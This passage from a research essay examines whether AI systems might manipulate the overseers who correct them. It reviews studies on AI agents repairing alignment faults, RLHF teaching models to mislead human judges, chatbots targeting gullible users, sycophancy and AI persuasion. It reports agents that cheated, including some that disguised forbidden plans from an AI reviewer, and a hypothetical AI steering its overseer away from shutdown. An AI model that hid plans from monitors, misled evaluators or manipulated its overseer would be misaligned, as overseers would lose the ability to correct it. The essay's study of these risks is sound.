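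Researchers have also tried to avoid relying on the judgment of any single future self. A commenter on Byrnes's post, who had low confidence in the details, roughly described one such proposal from the Alignment Research Center. The AI imagines the person's future self after each action it could take, and it takes an action only if those future selves like it on the whole. It would not show the person an advertisement that would make them love paperclips, because almost all of their other future selves would be horrified by the result.

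The same commenter worked through a case in which the AI could show someone experiences that affect how much she cares about cats compared with dogs. If the available experiences push equally in both directions, her average future self has the same preference she has now. But suppose one powerful experience moves her one unit toward cats, and none moves her toward dogs. The average then moves by 0.5 if half of the imagined futures include that experience, but by only 0.1 if a tenth do. The answer depends on how much weight each future gets, so somebody has to choose the weights, which in the billionaire's case means deciding how many of his imagined selves have visited a slaughterhouse.

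### Leaving it to the overseer

An AI may not need a definition of manipulation if it can learn which kinds of influence people regard as good or bad. Byrnes discusses this possibility and says it means giving up on a precise concept and relying on human judgment. Christiano's derivation already works this way, since it requires only that the AI predict the overseer's objections. The AI can predict that the overseer would object to a lie without knowing what she should ultimately value. Armstrong's argument therefore weakens the derivation less than it weakens a formal rule against manipulation.

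The drawback is that the overseer's judgment may change. Byrnes fears that if human culture decides what counts as manipulation, an AI with strong goals of its own could gradually change the culture. Christiano's act-based agent isn't supposed to have such goals, so it has no motive to do this deliberately, but it could still do it by accident.

Several commenters thought Byrnes was too pessimistic. One agreed that nobody can draw the line precisely, but argued that people can judge well enough to get a future they like very much, even if it isn't the one they would like most. An overseer could tell a corrigible AI not to do anything she would consider manipulation, and to bring her the borderline cases. If the AI liked pink ponies and planned to keep describing futures in ways that made ponies look wonderful, it would have to tell her about the plan, and she could forbid it.

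The reply was that an AI could look for whatever changed her mind without breaking her rule. It might steer her away from asking the question that would lead her to shut it off, or arrange for someone else to ask it. Once her mind had changed, she would see nothing wrong, although she would have objected if she had seen the whole process in advance. The first commenter answered that an AI that truly wanted to follow her instruction would use all its intelligence to avoid manipulating her and would not search for gaps in the rule. They were disagreeing about whether training can produce such an AI, and a better definition of manipulation wouldn't settle that.

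The first commenter also argued that if an honest, corrigible AI talks you into preferring some future, you probably do like that future a lot. This is a reasonable answer for the billionaire, who could be happy with any of several charities. It is less reassuring if the AI convinces its overseer that she no longer needs to check its work. She might be just as satisfied with that conclusion, but she would stop making the corrections that the basin argument depends on.

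Even consent given in advance is fallible. Someone else in the discussion suggested that manipulation becomes guidance when a person agrees to it, as in therapy or life coaching. Another participant replied that a fair number of people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated. They had judged the coach's character and ability beforehand, and they now think they judged wrongly. But they did notice, and most of them could compare the coach's advice with what friends and family told them. An overseer who relied on her AI for most of what she knew would find it harder to notice or to make such comparisons.

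## Evidence on how AI systems affect the people who correct them

The basin argument works in practice only if AI systems can fix faults in AI systems and the overseer keeps noticing those faults while she works with the AI. Researchers have tested both conditions with existing models. They have also measured how far a conversation with an AI moves people's opinions and how long the change lasts.

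None of these experiments used an act-based agent of the kind Christiano describes. In some, researchers trained a model to win approval, and in others they told it to persuade. The results therefore neither refute nor confirm his prediction that a corrigible AI would avoid misleading its overseer. They are better evidence about human overseers, because a corrigible AI's overseer would have the same weaknesses as the people in these experiments.

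### AI systems that repair other AI systems

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI can repair other models. The researchers had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, try to remove one fault at a time from small, publicly available language models. Eight of the ten faults were sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), deception, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, hiding uncertainty, and reward hacking (exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The other two were vulnerability to jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, and to prompt injections, which hide an instruction in the data a model is processing.

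Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, train the model with it for about 30 minutes, and get a score from a separate evaluator. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

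Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

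In the basin argument, each AI helps build a better successor, and one of their experiments comes close to this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only those ten faults. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

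These results are good evidence that AI can repair faults that people have already described and learned to measure. They provide little evidence about the four conditions on the overseer, because the experiments used fixed tests in her place. A fixed test's standard doesn't change, so the design guarantees constancy and independence, and it assumes competence. Everything Chen and colleagues found is compatible with Gillen's claim that developers fix only the faults they can see. They name unknown faults as a way their approach could fail, since the agents would have no score to improve. They also found that when agents worked against a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. An overseer with only one way of looking for a fault might therefore get a model that has learned to satisfy her but still has the fault.

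*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the more general argument that research by AI agents could contain systematic errors that both the agents and the humans miss, even if no AI sabotages the work. Developers would then be confident in a model that was misaligned. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release audits did not alert it to severe misalignment that it later found in its models.

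The agents were not always cooperative either. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. Usually the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that had to approve it. Of the models in these experiments, Claude models come closest to AI whose developer wants it to be corrigible, since Anthropic instructs them in its constitution not to deceive the people they answer to. The eight disguised plans were a small share of the total, and none of the cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. But a corrigible helper in Christiano's sense would have pointed out the problem with its plan, and the monitoring might not have caught a better disguise.

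### Approval and the approver's judgment

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. They usually automate the rating with a reward model, a second system that imitates the human ratings. If the language model learns to give answers that merely look right, the overseer may no longer be competent to correct it, even though she herself has not changed.

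Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The judges saw work from models before and after RLHF and didn't know which was which. The models were hardly more accurate after RLHF, but the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent on the reading task and from 29.6 to 47.9 percent on the programming task.

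The reading result now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage. The language model saw a version so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions couldn't be answered from it. Because it had little chance of learning to answer correctly, it learned to give answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward.

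Their own check was limited, since they reran only one of the three training set-ups and didn't repeat the human judgments. The exploitation also didn't appear when they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, but they question how strongly ordinary RLHF produces the effect.

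The original figures still support the narrower claim that hurried people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to please a judge who can't check the facts. An overseer might be in that judge's position if her AI knew far more than she did. The experiment tests only competence. The answers became harder to judge during the experiment, but the people didn't get worse at judging.

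Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on the reactions of ordinary users has led to misleading behavior in real products. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to play the users and give a thumbs up or down. In one setting, the users talked to a chatbot therapist. Even when only 2 percent of them were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background information and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else.

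Williams and colleagues built the gullibility into their simulation, so their result doesn't show how many real people would reward such a model. But it illustrates how an engineer could overlook the problem. If 2 percent of users are gullible, a random sample of 50 conversations has about a 36 percent chance of including none of them. Standard safety evaluations might not help, because adding safety training improved the model's scores on them but barely reduced the harmful behavior. Filtering the training data with another AI worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

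Another of their settings is relevant to independence and endorsement. The simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who did it enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. It gained approval by changing what people did, much as the assistant in Carroll and colleagues' example gained by soothing Alice about her diet. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. Their model also pursued high ratings, which an approval-directed agent is designed not to do.

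*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end of one that lasted three weeks, people were nearly as likely to take personal problems to a sycophantic AI as to close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives. When participants could choose between styles of AI, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, though they didn't think its advice was better.

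The AI had changed these people, so they were no longer independent of it. An overseer's competence may also be at risk, because friends who don't use the AI are one of the overseer's few outside checks on it. But the participants wanted personal advice and had no reason to look for faults in the AI. Someone whose job is to find faults might be more guarded.

The evidence on whether sycophancy makes people overconfident is mixed. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out the rule behind some numbers. Examples chosen to fit a person's guess made them more certain without bringing them closer to the truth, whereas random examples of the real rule showed them numbers they didn't expect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with an AI that was either objective, flattering to some degree, or unmodified. They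 changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, and their confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions.

The discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges, so a slower effect of flattery could easily have gone unnoticed. People did rate the objective AI lower for respect (3.66) than the most flattering version (4.47). Training an AI on such ratings would reward flattery, whether or not flattery affected anyone's confidence.

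AI can also improve human judgment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, which expert raters had labeled accurate or inaccurate. People working alone were right 75.1 percent of the time on average, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time. In the best arrangement, the AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and people judged the other 280 using search results and quotations that the AI had found. Their combined accuracy was 91.3 percent.

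When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence as well as the evidence, they relied on the AI too much. As they gained practice, the evidence alone stopped helping them, and some of the other kinds of help made them less accurate.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how competent an overseer is with AI assistance. Jain and colleagues built the fact-checker to help people supervise AI, which is part of what Christiano wants from a corrigible system, though they didn't try to make it corrigible in general. It had no motive to deceive anyone, and people still deferred to it when it was wrong. That supports Dai's view that an honest adviser can lead people to wrong conclusions. It also suggests that having the AI supply evidence without giving a verdict would be a partial remedy. Jain and colleagues could measure over-reliance only because they knew which sentences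 were accurate, and nobody has a comparable set of known answers to moral questions.

### How far conversation moves people, and for how long

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of persuasion experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Some talked to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters had time to prepare and could win cash prizes, and they moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with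 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Most of the effect had disappeared when 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, an AI had raised much more money for charity than professional canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Hackenburg and colleagues had registered the original experiments in advance but not this follow-up.

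The models in these experiments were instructed to persuade people, and nobody was trying to make them corrigible. A single conversation with an AI that was only trying to help would probably change people's views less. But an overseer would talk with her AI many times, and she would have better reasons to trust it than these participants had to trust a stranger who might have been a machine.

Participants could hardly tell when they were hearing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Christiano argues that an AI can easily predict that its overseer would object to being misled. This finding doesn't contradict him, because people may object strongly to something they fail to notice. But if an AI did get the prediction wrong, its overseer might not notice and so might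 not be able to correct it.

Other studies found that effects faded at different rates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor was better than a textbook at correcting false beliefs, but much of its advantage was gone after two months. People who had used either one still did better than people who had used neither. Many studies don't measure whether effects last. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for example, measured how manipulative AI changed the beliefs of 1,035 people, but only immediately after the conversation.

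*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that, in a study of 400 people, a reflective conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The change was just as large 14 days later. Such an influence violates independence but might strengthen competence, because an overseer who doubts herself has more reason to check. But a higher humility score doesn't guarantee that she would find more errors, and two weeks is a short time.

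How much these effects fade matters for the drift model, in which a slight but constant push kept moving the overseer and her AI further from where they started. Suppose a daily conversation moves an overseer by 0.1 points, always in the same direction, and each shift loses 60 percent of its remaining size every month. The total shift would level off at about 3.3 points. But if a tenth of each shift never faded, that part alone would add about 3.7 points every year without limit.

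The existing data can't settle which case is more realistic. At a steady loss of 60 percent a month, almost none of the AI's effect would remain after ten months, yet Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 14 percent of it. This may mean some of the change is permanent. But the one-month figure comes from a different study and covers only GPT-4o, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues averaged over several models. The true effect at the later date could also plausibly have been anything from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The calculation also assumes that small shifts simply add up. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

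### The missing experiment

None of these studies follows an overseer and the AI she is correcting at the same time. Chen and colleagues retrained models repeatedly, but against fixed tests. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for months after they talked to models, but those people weren't correcting the models. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes closest on the human side. Its participants discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with one of four AI models over four weeks, and the researchers recorded how persuasive each session was. They designed the dataset to study how receptive different people are to AI, so it covers only half of the process in the basin argument.

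In the missing experiment, researchers would first record an overseer's views on a range of questions, including which changes in those views she would welcome. She would then talk to a model, use its advice and correct it. The researchers would retrain the model on her corrections and repeat the cycle for many rounds. At each round, they would compare both her views and the model's with the original record, because, as in the drift model, measuring only the gap between her views and the model's would not be enough.

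A few additions would let such an experiment test each of the conditions. A control group that answered the same questions without the model would show how much views change anyway. To measure the overseer's competence, the researchers could plant faults in the model and count how many she found in early and late rounds. Some questions should have answers the researchers know, so that they could tell learning from drift. For the other questions, they could compare the changes in her views with those she had said she would welcome.

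If Christiano is right, the model should adjust to the overseer more than she adjusts to it, she should keep finding planted faults, and her views should change mainly in ways she approved of beforehand. If Dai is right, the two could come to agree just as closely while her views changed in ways she hadn't approved. The researchers would need to run the experiment with at least two models, one trained for approval and one trained to be corrigible, to tell whether corrigibility made any difference.

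Keeping several hundred people at the task for months would cost much more than retraining. Each training run in Chen and colleagues' study took about half an hour on a single processor, though the models were small. The results would also apply only to models about as persuasive as today's, and a far more capable AI might change its overseer's judgments much more easily.
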